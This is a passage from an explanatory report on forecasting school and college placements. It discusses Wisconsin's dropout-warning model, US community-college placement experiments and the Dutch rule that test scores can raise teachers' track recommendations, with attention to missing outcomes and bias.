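Long-range forecasts always depend on old records. Wisconsin's model for eighth-graders in 2020–21 had to learn from pupils who were in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16, because later pupils had not yet had time to graduate. A system that places Sam in 2026 has the same problem. The most recent pupils who could have completed a six-year track started it in 2020, during the pandemic. If secondary schools have since added support or raised their standards, the 70 per cent may be out of date.

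The data that go into a system can change too. When Wisconsin introduced a new state test, the margins of error grew and more pupils got a moderate-risk label. When schools closed in spring 2020 and pupils could not take the tests, the department used sixth-grade scores in place of the missing seventh-grade ones. The system's accuracy in use was 0.80, lower than the 0.86 its developer had estimated in early tests.

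Moving a system between districts causes a similar problem. A small district may have too few past pupils to train its own model and may have to borrow records from elsewhere, as *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) points out. Suppose Sam's school marks strictly, so that a 7 out of 10 there would be an 8 in the district that supplied the records. A model trained on those records would treat Sam's 7 like a 7 from that district and underestimate Sam and everyone else in the school.

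Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *Reassessing the Role of Standardized Tests in University Admissions*, found signs of this with university grades. They studied applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Applicants' earlier grades alone explained 8 per cent of the variation in their first-semester grades in economics and statistics. Adding information about the strength of their earlier universities raised this to 18 per cent.

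Before a district relies on a system, it can check for such errors by running the system on local pupils from earlier years whose results are known. Perdomo and colleagues also advise against assuming that their own findings hold in a place as different as New York City.

### Better forecasts, mostly the same decisions

Gaebler and colleagues mainly studied how much a standardised test, the GRE, improves admissions. In 13,092 applications from nine admissions rounds, adding GRE scores to grades and university strength raised the explained variation from 18 to 35 per cent. When they simulated admitting the top 20 per cent of applicants, the class chosen using GRE scores had an average grade of 3.63, compared with 3.58 for the class chosen without them.

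Nearly doubling the explained variation improved grades by only 0.05 points. About 87 per cent of applicants got the same decision either way, because most forecasts changed without crossing the cut-off. Those whose decisions changed were mostly close to the cut-off, where the applicants who gained a place differed little from those who lost one.

A formula gives the approximate size of the gain, provided that forecasts and grades follow bell curves:

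gain = spread of grades × increase in correlation × selection factor

The correlation is the square root of the explained variation, so it rose from about 0.43 to 0.59, an increase of 0.16. The selection factor is 1.4 when a programme admits 20 per cent of applicants and 2.1 when it admits 5 per cent. If the spread of grades (their standard deviation) were 0.25 points, the gain for a programme admitting 20 per cent would be 0.25 × 0.16 × 1.4, or about 0.06 points.

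The same thing would happen in Sam's school. With a cut-off of 60 per cent, a better system that lowered Sam's forecast from 70 to 66 would leave the recommendation unchanged. If it lowered Noah's from 62 to 58, his recommendation would change, but his forecast was already close to the cut-off. An exceptional fact, such as a serious illness, can move a forecast much further, so extra information is most likely to be worth collecting in those cases.

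Gaebler and colleagues also used language models to turn transcripts, essays, résumés and recommendation letters into 396 more measures. Without GRE scores in the model, these measures raised the explained variation from 18 to 24 per cent. When the model already included GRE scores, they added almost nothing across all applicants but raised the explained variation from 28 to 32 per cent among students who enrolled. Using the whole file reduced the benefit of the GRE to 0.03 grade points.

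One of their results supports letting a system decide. They scored applicants from 4 to 20 on a scale that combined academic strength with leadership, public service and openness to others' views. Applicants chosen by a model without GRE scores averaged 15.5, while those the admissions staff admitted averaged 14.9, even though the staff had seen the GRE scores. But the model chose applicants to maximise their scores on this scale, and the staff may have valued things it leaves out. The researchers also had to estimate grades for most applicants, because only 2,159 attended the programme.

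## Whether a forecast shows which placement is better for the child

A placement decision needs two forecasts, one for how the child would do in each placement. Sam's 70 per cent chance of completing the higher track is only one of them, so it doesn't show that the higher track is better for Sam. Similarly, a 70 per cent recovery rate after an operation doesn't show that the operation helps, because some of those patients might have recovered anyway.

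A school that looks at only one forecast can get its placements the wrong way round. Suppose a college knows that two students have these chances of eventually passing college mathematics.

| Student | Starts in the college-level course | Starts in a remedial course | Gain from starting at college level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Ben | 45% | 25% | 20 points |

With a cut-off of 60 per cent, the college sends Ana to the college-level course and Ben to the remedial one, although Ben has ten times as much to gain from the college-level course. This can happen even if all four forecasts are perfectly accurate. Bergman and colleagues mention that a placement system could predict the gain instead of the chance of passing, but say colleges don't seem to set their systems up that way.

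### The half of the records that is missing

Predicting the gain is difficult because each past pupil started in only one track. Of the 1,000 pupils with Sam's scores, 400 started in the higher track and 600 in the lower. The case database shows how each pupil did after starting in their track, but not how they would have done had they started in the other.

The 70 per cent applies to all 1,000 students only if the 400 and the other 600 were alike. Teachers chose the 400, perhaps because those students worked without reminders or had help at home, and the file may not record either. In that case, fewer than 70 per cent of the 600 would probably have completed the higher track. If the 400 differed only in having more insistent parents, 70 per cent might be about right for everyone.

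Without guessing at the teachers' reasons, it is still possible to work out how many of the 1,000 could have completed the higher track if all of them had started there:

1. The database shows that 280 of the 400 completed it.
2. If none of the 600 would have done so, the total is 280, or 28 per cent.
3. If all 600 would have done so, the total is 880, or 88 per cent.

The lower limit rises if we also assume that starting in the higher track never harms a pupil's chance of completing it. The 60 pupils who started lower, moved up and completed the higher track would then also have completed it if they had started there, so the total is at least 340, or 34 per cent. The upper limit stays at 88 per cent, because all the other 540 could still have completed it too.

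By the same steps, if all 1,000 pupils had started in the lower track, between 60 and 460 would have moved up and completed the higher track. Under the added assumption, the 120 pupils who started in the higher track and failed to complete it would also have failed if they had started in the lower track, so the maximum falls to 340.

| Where all 1,000 start | Complete the higher track, no assumption | If a higher start never harms |
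|---|---|---|
| Higher track | 28–88% | 34–88% |
| Lower track | 6–46% | 6–34% |

Without any assumption, a higher start could reduce completion by as much as 18 percentage points or increase it by as much as 82. A database of a million pupils in the same proportions would give the same ranges, because it would still lack each pupil's result under the other placement. The assumption is also open to doubt, because a pupil who gained confidence near the top of a lower-track class might have given up near the bottom of a higher one.

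Sam's chances are even less certain. Sam's teacher recommended the lower track, so Sam may share whatever traits led teachers to recommend it for the 600. The database contains no direct evidence of how those 600 would have done had they started higher. The share of them who would have completed the higher track could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent, or from 10 to 100 per cent if starting higher never harms a student.

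None of this makes the teacher right, because a teacher who has recommended the lower track for 300 pupils hasn't seen how they would have done in the higher one either. The teacher may remember some who struggled even in the lower track, but that isn't evidence of how the rest would have done in the higher track.

### Placements that make their own forecasts come true

A placement also changes what happens to the child, which can make a system look more accurate than it is. Suppose a system had forecast that none of the 600 would complete the higher track, and their schools had therefore started them all in the lower one. Since 540 of them did not complete the higher track, the system would appear to have been right 90 per cent of the time. But if 300 of the 600 would have completed the higher track had they started in it, the system would have been wrong about half of them, and the records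 would show only 60 of those errors, the children who moved up.

Community colleges' registration rules can produce this effect. *College Course Placement Based on Multiple Measures Assessment* (Litschwartz, Cullinan and Hill, 2024) explains that colleges block students from registering for the college-level course until they finish the remedial one, unless they win a special appeal. A student who drops out before then never gets the chance to show that they could have passed the college-level course, contrary to the forecast.

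A school that always follows its system also stops collecting evidence that could show its forecasts are wrong. If no pupil with a forecast below 60 per cent enters the higher track, next year's database will contain no such pupils who started there. When a teacher persuades the school to place a pupil with a forecast of 50 per cent in the higher track, the result can fill part of this gap, although the pupils teachers argue for may not be typical of those with that forecast.

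### The choice of outcome

Even complete records would not settle which result the school should aim for. Suppose it somehow knew all of these invented figures for Sam:

| Result | Higher track | Lower track | Better for Sam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the higher track | 60% | 15% | Higher |
| Leaves school with any qualification | 80% | 95% | Lower |
| Average mark out of ten | 6.1 | 7.3 | Lower |
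| Enjoys school at 14 | 55% | 70% | Lower |
| Has a close friend in class | 85% | 65% | Higher |

A system built to predict completion of the higher track would recommend that track, and one built to predict marks would recommend the lower one. Marks are an especially poor goal because a 7 in an easier course doesn't mean the same as a 7 in a harder one. A system designed to maximise them could send nearly every child to the lower track. The school could combine all five results in one score, but somebody would have to decide how much a close friend is worth compared with a qualification. Many schools also don't record friendships or enjoyment.

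The choice matters even when everyone agrees that passing a course is good. In Bergman and colleagues' simplified mathematics example, a college could also have chosen cut-offs stricter than 45 per cent. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Minimum chance of passing | Placed in the college-level course | Pass rate in that course | Passes per 100 students tested |
|---|---|---|---|
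| 45% | 40% | 60% | 24 |
| 55% | 20% | 70% | 14 |
| 65% | 10% | 75% | 7 or 8 |

The strictest cut-off gives the highest pass rate, but it also lets the fewest students take the course and pass. Some of the students it keeps out may pass later, after a remedial course. A college that judged its placement system by the pass rate alone would have a reason to turn away students who were more likely than not to pass.

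### The seven-college experiment

The most direct way to handle unseen outcomes is to let chance decide who gets which placement. Bergman and colleagues did something close to this with 12,544 new students at the seven colleges between 2016 and 2018. The colleges' software randomly assigned each student to be placed by either the standard test or the college's new equation. Students and their instructors did not know which method the software had used. The researchers calculated where both methods would place each student.

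Staff had chosen cut-offs that kept pass rates at their past level, which led to very different standards across the colleges. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Multiple Measures Assessment* (Kopko, Daniels and Cullinan, 2023) lists minimum chances of success from 26 to 73 per cent in mathematics and from 45 to 67 per cent in English. A student with a 50 per cent forecast in mathematics would have started at college level at three of the colleges and in a remedial course at two others.

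Of the 6,403 students placed by equation, 988 started in a higher mathematics course than the test would have given them and 491 in a lower one. In English, 3,145 started in a higher course and 367 in a lower one. The table shows what happened in the first term.

| First-term result | Students placed by test | Effect of using the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Placed in college-level mathematics | 37.6% | +6.6 points |
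| Enrolled in it | 28.0% | +2.6 points |
| Passed it | 15.5% | +1.9 points |
| Placed in college-level English | 49.1% | +32.2 points |
| Enrolled in it | 47.1% | +13.6 points |
| Passed it | 29.2% | +7.0 points |

Enrolment rose less than placement, partly because students could put off taking the course. Across all college-level courses, students placed by equation passed 63 per cent of the credits they attempted, compared with 64 per cent for the others. They also attempted 1.1 fewer remedial credits, or nearly a third fewer. Students placed by equation in both subjects earned 1.3 more college credits.

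The equations were better than the test at identifying students who would pass. Students whom only the equation would have sent to college-level mathematics passed about 50 per cent of the credits they attempted there, and students whom only the test would have sent passed 40 per cent. In English, the figures were 53 and 41 per cent. But this compares different students in the same course, so it doesn't show which of them gained most from taking it.

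Effects on placement differed between groups:

| Group | College-level mathematics | College-level English |
|---|---|---|
| White students | +10.6 points | +29.6 points |
| Black students | +5.7 points | +38.6 points |
| Hispanic students | +3.4 points | +30.8 points |
| Women | +13.9 points | +33.3 points |
| Men | +1.1 points | +31.7 points |

The effect for men in mathematics could be zero. After allowing for the number of comparisons they made, the researchers still found that women gained more than men in mathematics and that Black students gained more than white students in English. Hispanic students gained less than white students in mathematics. Remedial credits fell more for lower-income students than for others. Pass rates did not change reliably in any group.

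### What the experiment revealed about missing results

At one of the colleges, the test and the equation often disagreed, and at least one of them would have placed 99 per cent of students in college-level English and 93 per cent in college-level mathematics. Because the method used for each student was chosen at random, the researchers could see how nearly every kind of student did in the college-level courses, including students the test would have kept out.

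They used this to check how much the missing results harm predictions. They fitted one equation using only students whom the test would have sent to the college-level course, since those are the results a college normally has. They fitted another without that restriction and tested both on students whose results they had not used in fitting. In mathematics, the two equations made similar predictions and had almost the same average squared error, 0.23 and 0.22. In English, their predictions barely agreed. The error was 0.39 for the restricted equation and 0.23 for the other.

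In English, forecasts made from the ordinary records had an error of 0.39. Giving every student a 50 per cent chance would have done better, with an error of 0.25, because each forecast would miss by 0.5 and the miss is squared. In mathematics, using the ordinary records did hardly any harm. The English result comes from about 900 students at a single college, so the size of the problem may differ elsewhere. A college with only its ordinary records could not have known which subject had the problem.

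The researchers also used this college to compare students of different races who were equally likely to pass. They filled in the few missing results first to make the gap between the groups as large as possible and then to make it as small as possible, much like the calculation for Sam. In mathematics, Black students scored between 0.37 and 0.51 standard deviations lower on the test than white students with the same chance of passing. The gap in the equation's forecast was only 0.05 to 0.07 standard deviations. These ranges are narrow enough to be useful because just 7 per cent of the results were missing, compared with 60 per cent for Sam.

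Bergman told Inside Higher Ed, a news outlet, that it was a relief that the predictions seemed to hold up, because without an experiment nobody knows whether the assumptions behind them are sound. Counts of "misplaced" students call for similar caution because they also depend on forecasts of outcomes nobody observed. *Multiple Measures Placement Using Data Analytics*, an earlier report on the same colleges by Barnett, Bergman and colleagues (2018), estimated that the old methods had misplaced between a third and a half of past students. Most of these were students in remedial courses who would probably have passed the college-level one.

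### Students moved up and students moved down

Kopko and colleagues followed the students for nine terms, about four and a half years, for the Center for the Analysis of Postsecondary Readiness (CAPR), the research partnership that ran the trial. Across everyone who took the English placement test, the equations raised the share who completed college-level English by 2 percentage points. The gain in mathematics was no longer distinguishable from chance after the first term, and the equations had no detectable effect on degrees. The gaps between demographic groups in completing these courses did not change.

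Those averages include many students whom both methods would have placed in the same course. Kopko and colleagues therefore looked separately at students whom the methods would have placed differently. Random assignment determined whether these students started at college level, so comparing their outcomes comes close to providing both of the forecasts that a placement decision needs.

| What the equation did | Ever took the college-level course: placed by test | Placed by equation | Effect on completing it |
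|---|---|---|---|
| Moved students up in mathematics | 54% | 69% | +8 points |
| Moved students up in English | 64% | 78% | +7 points |
| Moved students down in mathematics | 78% | 62% | −5 points |
| Moved students down in English | 83% | 71% | −7 points |

Students did better when they started in the college-level course, whichever method had recommended it, so the equation helped those it moved up and harmed those it moved down. Its forecasts for the students it moved down may still have been accurate. Like Ben, these students had fairly low chances of passing, and even lower chances when they had to start in a remedial course.

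Kopko and colleagues conclude that the benefit probably came from letting more students into college-level courses, not from choosing them more accurately. If so, a college could have achieved much of that benefit by lowering the pass mark on its old test. CAPR's *Evaluation of Alternative Placement Systems and Student Outcomes*, which summarizes the whole project, also reports that students did better starting at college level whether or not the equation predicted they would succeed.

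Litschwartz and colleagues then combined the New York results with a trial at five colleges in Minnesota and Wisconsin, for a total of 29,999 students. The five colleges let students start at college level if they met the standard on any one measure, such as high school grades or a test. They used no equation, and nobody could move down. Moving up raised completion of the first college-level course by about 8 percentage points in each subject and added about two college credits. The share of students who earned a credential or transferred to a four-year college rose by an estimated 1.5 points or so, which could be chance.

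The new estimates for the New York students who moved down were again negative. In English, completion of the college-level course fell by 7 percentage points, and the share earning a credential or transferring fell by 5. In mathematics, completion fell by 3.4 points, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. Among all 29,999 students, changing the placement method made no clear difference to any of the main results, because the two methods gave the same placement to 68 per cent of students in English and 81 per cent in mathematics.

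Litschwartz and colleagues recommend that colleges consider sending more students directly to college-level courses. The trials support this for students like those who moved up or down. Moving up did not seem to work worse for students with lower high school grades, and in English it helped them more. The evidence is much weaker for students whom both methods sent to remedial courses. They made up about a quarter of those tested in English and more than 60 per cent in mathematics. None of them started at college level as part of the trials, so the trials could not measure how they would have done there.

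This also doesn't mean that Sam should enter the higher track. Students pay for a remedial course and spend time on it without earning credit towards a degree, so skipping it is often an advantage. A lower secondary track, however, teaches a full curriculum and leads to its own qualification. Each of Sam's options also lasts six years, while a college student who fails a course usually loses a term.

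The trials also don't show whether a placement system should override a teacher, because they compared new placement methods with tests, not with the judgement of anyone who had taught the students. In New York the test was a weak way to place students, particularly in English, so an equation could easily do better than the test and still do worse than Sam's teacher.

A similar experiment could compare a system with teachers. Schools would record both recommendations for every child and follow them when they agreed. When they disagreed and the family consented, the school would choose between them at random. The experiment would need many children. If 65 per cent of the children placed by the system completed the higher track and 55 per cent of those placed by teachers did, the difference could easily be due to chance with 100 children in each group, but that would be very unlikely with 1,000.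 For a six-year track like Sam's, the schools would also have to wait at least six years for the results.

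## The Dutch rule that test results can raise a teacher's recommendation

Since 2014, Dutch schools have had a national rule for cases much like Sam's, in which a teacher recommends one track and other evidence points to a higher one. That evidence comes from a standardised test of language and arithmetic. Unlike an AI placement system, the test measures only what a pupil can do now, and doesn't draw on past cases or predict whether the pupil will complete a track. But schools now have to act on the result much as they might have to act on an AI system's recommendation, and researchers have followed what happened to large numbers of pupils. Their findings therefore bear closely on whether outside evidence should be able to change a teacher's recommendation.

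### What the rule requires

The five main Dutch tracks, from lowest to highest, are lower vocational, middle vocational, upper vocational, college and university. Teachers can recommend one track or two neighbouring ones, such as college/university. Many secondary schools have combined classes that postpone the choice between two tracks by a year or two.

In the last year of primary school, the teacher provisionally recommends a track. The pupil also takes the test, and national cut-off scores convert the result into a track. *Monitor schooladvies en doorstroomtoets 2024-2025* (Vreeken, van Aarsen and van Eck, 2026) describes two versions of the rule and was written for the government agency that monitors it.

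| School years | Test points higher than the teacher | Test points lower |
|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 to 2022/23 | The school must reconsider its recommendation and may raise it. | Nothing changes. |
| From 2023/24 | The school must raise its recommendation, unless that is not in the pupil's interest. | Nothing changes. |

Under the original rule, the test served as a second opinion. Now, if the result is higher than the teacher's recommendation, the school must raise the recommendation to match or explain why it hasn't raised it fully. If the test pointed to the higher track for Sam, the school would have to recommend that track or give a reason not to. If Sam's teacher had recommended the higher track and the test had pointed to the lower one, the teacher's recommendation would stand.

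### Comparing pupils on either side of a cut-off

As with Wisconsin's warning labels, it is fairer to compare pupils just above a cut-off with pupils just below it. Comparing the pupils whom schools moved up with those they didn't would be misleading, because teachers presumably chose the ones they thought would cope. A lucky guess or two can separate pupils on either side of the cut-off, because scores on the most widely used test, Cito's, run from 501 to 550 and each point is worth about three correct answers.

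Andrea Ichino, Fabrizia Mealli and Javier Viviens give an example in *Do Test Scores Help Teachers Give Better Track Advice to Students?* Pupils with a college recommendation needed 540 points to qualify for college/university. In the group that started secondary school in 2015, 6 per cent of those who scored exactly 540 got a higher recommendation, compared with half a per cent of those who scored 539. Invented numbers show how researchers get from such a small difference to the effect of starting in the higher track:

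| | Just below the cut-off | Just above it |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Start in the higher track | 50 | 100 |
| In the higher track four years later | 200 | 235 |

Crossing the cut-off put 50 more pupils in the higher track at the start, and 35 more were in it four years later. So about 35 of the 50, or 70 per cent, were in the higher track after four years only because they had started in it. The comparison can't identify those pupils. It also provides no evidence about the 900 who would have started in the lower track with either score, or the 50 who would have started in the higher track with either.

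### Pupils held in the lower track

The economists Joppe de Ree, Matthijs Oosterveen and Dinand Webbink used this method in *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers*. They divide pupils into four types, according to which track they would be in after four years of secondary school:

| Type of pupil | If they start in the lower track | If they start in the higher track |
|---|---|---|
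| Always high | Higher | Higher |
| Always low | Lower | Lower |
| Trapped in track | Lower | Higher |
| Slow starter | Higher | Lower |

A slow starter might be an able child who has fallen behind in schoolwork and would catch up in an easier class but fail in a harder one. Nobody can tell which type Sam is, because Sam can start in only one track, but researchers can estimate how common each type is among the pupils who move up because of a cut-off.

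The types also give a reason why a rule might raise recommendations but never lower them. If a teacher can't tell whether a pupil is always low or trapped in track, starting high is safer, because an always-low pupil can move down later, but a trapped pupil who starts low will never get another chance. This reasoning fails for slow starters, because starting high harms them.

De Ree and colleagues studied three year groups, starting with the one that took the test in 2014/15, when revising the recommendation was optional. In the 2023 version of their paper, they estimate that between 50 and 90 per cent of the pupils who moved up because they reached a cut-off score were "trapped in track", meaning that they reached the higher track only because they started there. Most of the others were "always low", meaning that they would have ended up in the lower track wherever they started.

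| Teacher's first recommendation | Moved up, still in the higher track in year four | Moved up, back in the lower track by year four |
|---|---|---|
| Middle vocational | 92% | 8% |
| Upper vocational | 51% | 49% |
| Upper vocational/college | 98% | 2% |
| College | 67% | 33% |
| College/university | 52% | 48% |

Some pupils in the middle column could be always high, meaning they would have reached the higher track anyway. For the first four recommendations, the data are consistent with there being no always-high pupils and no slow starters, but the estimates are imprecise. Among pupils with an upper vocational recommendation, the two types together could make up about 40 per cent of those moved up. For college/university, the researchers could not rule out the two types, and the share who were trapped could be anywhere from 16 to 52 per cent.

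These results apply only to pupils near the cut-offs, who had already scored well for their recommendation. Even among these pupils, scoring above the cut-off changed the starting track of only about 4 to 10 in every 100. For the three recommendations missing from the table, it changed too few starting tracks to support an estimate. The study is therefore good evidence that teachers had set some Dutch recommendations too low, but not that most are too low.

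Many pupils still change tracks. About a fifth of all pupils with a college recommendation were in the university track four years later, and another fifth had dropped to upper vocational. Pupils can also move up by finishing one track and then entering the next, which usually takes an extra year and costs roughly €10,000 per pupil. The pupils counted as trapped had not moved up by the fourth year, although some may have done so later.

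The abstract of a later version of *The quality of school track assignment decisions by teachers* is more cautious. It stresses that an average effect can cover both pupils who gain from a higher track and pupils who lose from it, and that the method can only partly separate the two groups.

### Pupils moved up too far

Ichino and colleagues, in a paper they revised in February 2026, followed pupils for longer. They studied pupils who started secondary school in 2015 or 2016, again under the optional rule, and asked whether each one graduated from a higher track than the teacher had first recommended. They assumed that pupils still at school when the records ended would graduate from the track they were in, and that there were no slow starters.

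Their main estimates are easiest to understand as numbers per 1,000 pupils who scored exactly at a cut-off:

| Type of pupil | Moved up because of the cut-off | What the higher recommendation did | Share of that type moved up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapped in track | 44 | Let them complete the higher track | At least 6% |
| Always high | 15 | Saved them a later change of track | About 6% |
| Always low | 51 | Put them on course for a track they would not complete | At least 7% |

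The first percentage is the 44 divided by the number of trapped pupils in the 1,000. The records show only that this number is between 44 and 680. Dividing 44 by 680 gives about 6 per cent, which is why the researchers say "at least". So the rule gave a higher recommendation to at least 6 per cent of the pupils near a cut-off who needed one to complete the higher track. It did not raise the number of successful pupils in the country by 6 per cent.

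Nearly half of the pupils who were moved up did not complete the higher track. This result looks worse than the 2023 results partly because graduating from a track is harder than being in it in year four. The researchers also count pupils as misplaced if the school moved them from college to college/university and they then earned a college diploma. Combined classes exist to postpone the choice between college and university, so some of these misplacements probably did little harm.

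De Ree and his co-authors found that secondary schools sometimes used the test scores directly and placed pupils higher than the teacher's recommendation allowed. They suggest schools may have done this to even out class sizes. This practice complicates both studies. The calculation of the 44 pupils assumes that the test affected their results only through the teacher's revised recommendation. When Ichino and his co-authors relaxed that assumption, their minimum estimates stayed much the same, although the direct effect of a good score was sizeable for some groups.

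### Weighing the two mistakes

To judge the rule as a whole, Ichino and colleagues compare the harm of leaving a capable pupil with too low a recommendation with the harm of moving a pupil up too far. They set the first to 1 and let the second be a weight, *w*, between 0 and 1. They expect *w* to be well below 1, because a misplaced pupil has to change track, while a trapped pupil may earn less for life. Using the numbers in the table:

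net benefit per 1,000 pupils = 44 + 15 − 51 × *w*

The benefit is equivalent to about 33 pupils if moving a pupil up too far is half as bad as holding one back, and to 8 if the two are equally bad. Even the figure of 8 may be slightly too high, because the researchers replaced a negative estimate for one group of always-high pupils with zero.

For all recommendations combined, the researchers could not show that revision did more harm than good, even with *w* at 1. But revision did significantly more harm than good for students with a college recommendation once *w* exceeded about 0.3, and for those with an upper vocational recommendation once it exceeded about 0.5. The researchers consider weights that high implausible.

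A weight of 0.3 doesn't seem implausible. It means that moving three or four pupils up too far does about as much harm as holding one back, and a family that has watched a child fail for two years might agree. A lack of proof that revision is harmful doesn't show that it helps. The calculation supports the optional rule overall, but less firmly for children with a college recommendation. It also assumes that completing a harder track is always better for the pupil, which would be wrong for a child who wants to be a carpenter.

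Teachers were more likely to revise recommendations for immigrant pupils than for other pupils of the same type. In the vocational tracks, the same was true for pupils from households with below-average incomes. The researchers found no such difference between boys and girls. They conclude that access to test scores made recommendations fairer, although it also moved up more immigrant pupils who were always low.

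The comparisons between groups also depend on the assumption that the records contain everything about a child that influenced the teacher's decision to revise. The comparisons would be less reliable if teachers considered behaviour in class, which the records don't include.

### What changed when revision became compulsory

In a letter to parliament in April 2026, the Dutch education ministry, the Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap (2026), reported that about 28 per cent of pupils had test results above their provisional recommendation. Schools had revised fewer than 30 per cent of eligible recommendations before the 2023 change and revised 71 per cent in 2024/25. The monitoring report gives more detail:

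| | Last years of the optional rule | 2023/24 | 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible recommendations that schools revised | Under 30% | 76% | 71% |
| All pupils who ended with a higher recommendation | About 10% | 24% | 20% |
| Schools that revised all or a large majority | 8–9% | 58% | 50% |
| Schools that seldom or never revised | 61–62% | 16% | 18% |

The second row gives a rough idea of how often the new rule changes a school's decision. When schools were free to choose, they raised the recommendations of about one pupil in ten. They now raise about two in ten, probably because the rule requires it for the additional one in ten. This is the nearest Dutch equivalent to overriding educators, although some of the teachers may have agreed with the change once they saw the test result.

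Teachers did not necessarily underestimate all the pupils in the 28 per cent. Since 2018, each test result has covered two neighbouring tracks, except at the very top. A pupil whose teacher recommends college can therefore get a result of upper vocational/college or college/university, but not college alone. The college/university result counts as higher than the teacher's recommendation even though it includes college. This helps explain why 93 per cent of pupils with a lower vocational recommendation tested above it.

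The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. Vreeken and colleagues sort pupils by an official estimate of how far their circumstances hold them back at school. In the most disadvantaged group, 38 per cent tested above their recommendation, compared with 14 per cent in the most advantaged. But among pupils with the same provisional recommendation, the gap was small or absent. For instance, among pupils with a college/university recommendation, 14 per cent of each group tested above it. Disadvantaged pupils more often have vocational recommendations, and pupils of every background often test above those.

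Schools in the most urban areas also revised a larger share of eligible recommendations (83 per cent) than schools in the least urban areas (63 per cent). Both groups follow the same law, so they apparently differ on when a higher track is not in a child's interest.

The rule already had some effect when revision was optional. In 2020, the government cancelled the test because of the pandemic, so schools had no results that could lead them to raise a recommendation. Final recommendations fell that year, and pupils entered secondary school at a slightly lower level on average. Both recovered a year later, when the test returned. Provisional recommendations were also lower in 2020, so the cancellation explains only part of the drop.

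### Whether the pupils moved up will stay there

The results from the optional years may not hold under the compulsory rule, because schools now move up many pupils whom their teachers would not have moved. Suppose 100 pupils just reach a cut-off. Under the optional rule, schools moved up roughly 10 of them, perhaps the most promising. If schools now move up 70, the overall result will depend mostly on how the other 60 do.

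| How many of the extra 60 complete the higher track | Gains | Misplacements, each counted as half as bad | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 22.5 | −7.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 24 | 24 | 18 | +6 |

Compulsory revision could therefore be worthwhile even if most of the extra pupils eventually moved down. On these invented numbers, a third of them would need to complete the track. Because the table assumes that everyone who completes the track needed the higher start, the real threshold would be somewhat higher.

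Early figures on moves between tracks don't yet show whether that many succeed, because they cover pupils who left primary school before revision became compulsory. The first group under the new rule entered secondary school in 2024 and reached its third year only in 2026. After three years of secondary school, between 71 and 72 per cent of the earlier pupils are in the track they were finally recommended. Among the most disadvantaged, 21 per cent have moved down or repeated a year, compared with 9 per cent of the most advantaged. The most disadvantaged are also the most likely to have moved above their recommendation, at 12 per cent compared with 7 per cent of the most advantaged.

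The agency's two previous reports found a considerable rise in the share of pupils who were below their recommendation in the third year. Vreeken and colleagues think the growing use of combined recommendations may explain this, since a pupil recommended for college/university eventually has to end up in one of the two. They now count either track as matching the recommendation, and by that measure the share of pupils in a matching track has hardly changed.

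In the optional years, de Ree and colleagues found little sign that pupils above a cut-off had to repeat more years. The exception was pupils with an upper vocational/college recommendation, among whom the share who had progressed normally by the fourth year was 3 percentage points lower just above the cut-off than just below it. That difference is small across the whole group, but the cut-off changed the starting track of only about 5 per cent of these pupils. If the drop came from them, many of those who stayed in the higher track needed an extra year to do so.

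A revised recommendation also leaves part of the decision to the secondary school. Among pupils with a combined recommendation, which covers two tracks, 51 per cent of the most advantaged ended up in the upper track or higher, compared with 41 per cent of the most disadvantaged. Two children with the same combined recommendation after revision may therefore still have different chances of reaching the upper track.

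### Different tests and the case against compulsion

Schools can choose from six approved test providers. The choice of test matters more when the rule is compulsory, because a slightly more generous test could entitle a child to a higher recommendation when a stricter one would not. Both cut-off studies used only Cito results, so they can't show whether the tests are equally strict. The Ministerie van Onderwijs, Cultuur en Wetenschap is considering how many providers there should be and says a single-provider system is not feasible before 2029. A country that let schools buy placement systems from competing companies would face the same risk that some are more generous than others.

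Schools also have reasonable grounds for objecting to being required to raise a recommendation. The test covers only language and arithmetic, while a teacher has also seen how a child copes with setbacks and long assignments. Test scores also depend partly on luck. Suppose a teacher has recommended the right track for 100 pupils, and the test puts 10 of them too high by chance and 10 too low. An upward-only rule raises the first 10 recommendations and leaves the other 10 unchanged, so it makes 10 correct recommendations wrong. A good reason for an exception would be evidence that a high score was a fluke, such as much weaker results on several earlier tests.

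So far, there is little sign that teachers have responded to the rule by making cautious provisional recommendations and relying on the test to raise them. The share of pupils who test above their recommendation fell from 37 per cent in 2020/21 to 28 per cent in 2024/25, and provisional recommendations for the college and university tracks have stayed fairly steady. However, fewer pupils now reach the top levels on the test, which could hide a small change in teachers' behaviour.

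Some members of parliament worry more about schools that refuse to revise. At parliament's request, the agency looked for schools that had revised no recommendations even though at least five pupils qualified, and it found about 29. The ministry is discussing with the schools inspectorate whether to investigate their reasons. A school might refuse because its teachers know those pupils well or because they dislike the rule in general, and we can't tell which from the number of revisions alone.

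The effects of the compulsory rule should be easier to measure. When schools moved up only a few pupils at each cut-off, researchers could learn only about those few. If the rule changes most eligible recommendations, researchers could also learn what happens to pupils whose teachers had doubts. The first pupils under the new rule can finish the four-year vocational tracks in 2028 and the six-year university track in 2030.

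## Whether the system or the educator is less biased

In 2016 the Dutch schools inspectorate reported that pupils from poorer families got lower recommendations than better-off pupils with the same test scores. *Teacher bias or measurement error?* describes how this finding fuelled a public debate about teachers' role as gatekeepers and contributed to the government's decision to make revision compulsory.

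Bias here means treating equally able children differently because of the group they belong to, so unequal results alone do not show bias. Suppose 60 of 100 better-off pupils and 40 of 100 poorer pupils are ready for the higher track. A school that places exactly those 100 pupils in it is unbiased, although its results are unequal. If the school instead placed 50 from each group, its results would be equal, but it would turn away at least ten better-off pupils who are ready and place at least ten poorer pupils who are not. The gap in readiness may come from years of unfairness, but changing who makes the placement decision will not remove it.

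The difficulty is knowing which children are equally able. Researchers usually judge this by a test score, and much of the disagreement about bias is about how far to trust that score.

### Bias in teachers' recommendations

*Are tracking recommendations biased?* (2023), by Anatolia Batruch and colleagues, reviewed 27 recent articles on how teachers recommend tracks. According to a summary on the Dutch education blog Onderwijskunde (2023), teachers recommended lower tracks for pupils from poorer families than for better-off pupils who performed equally well.

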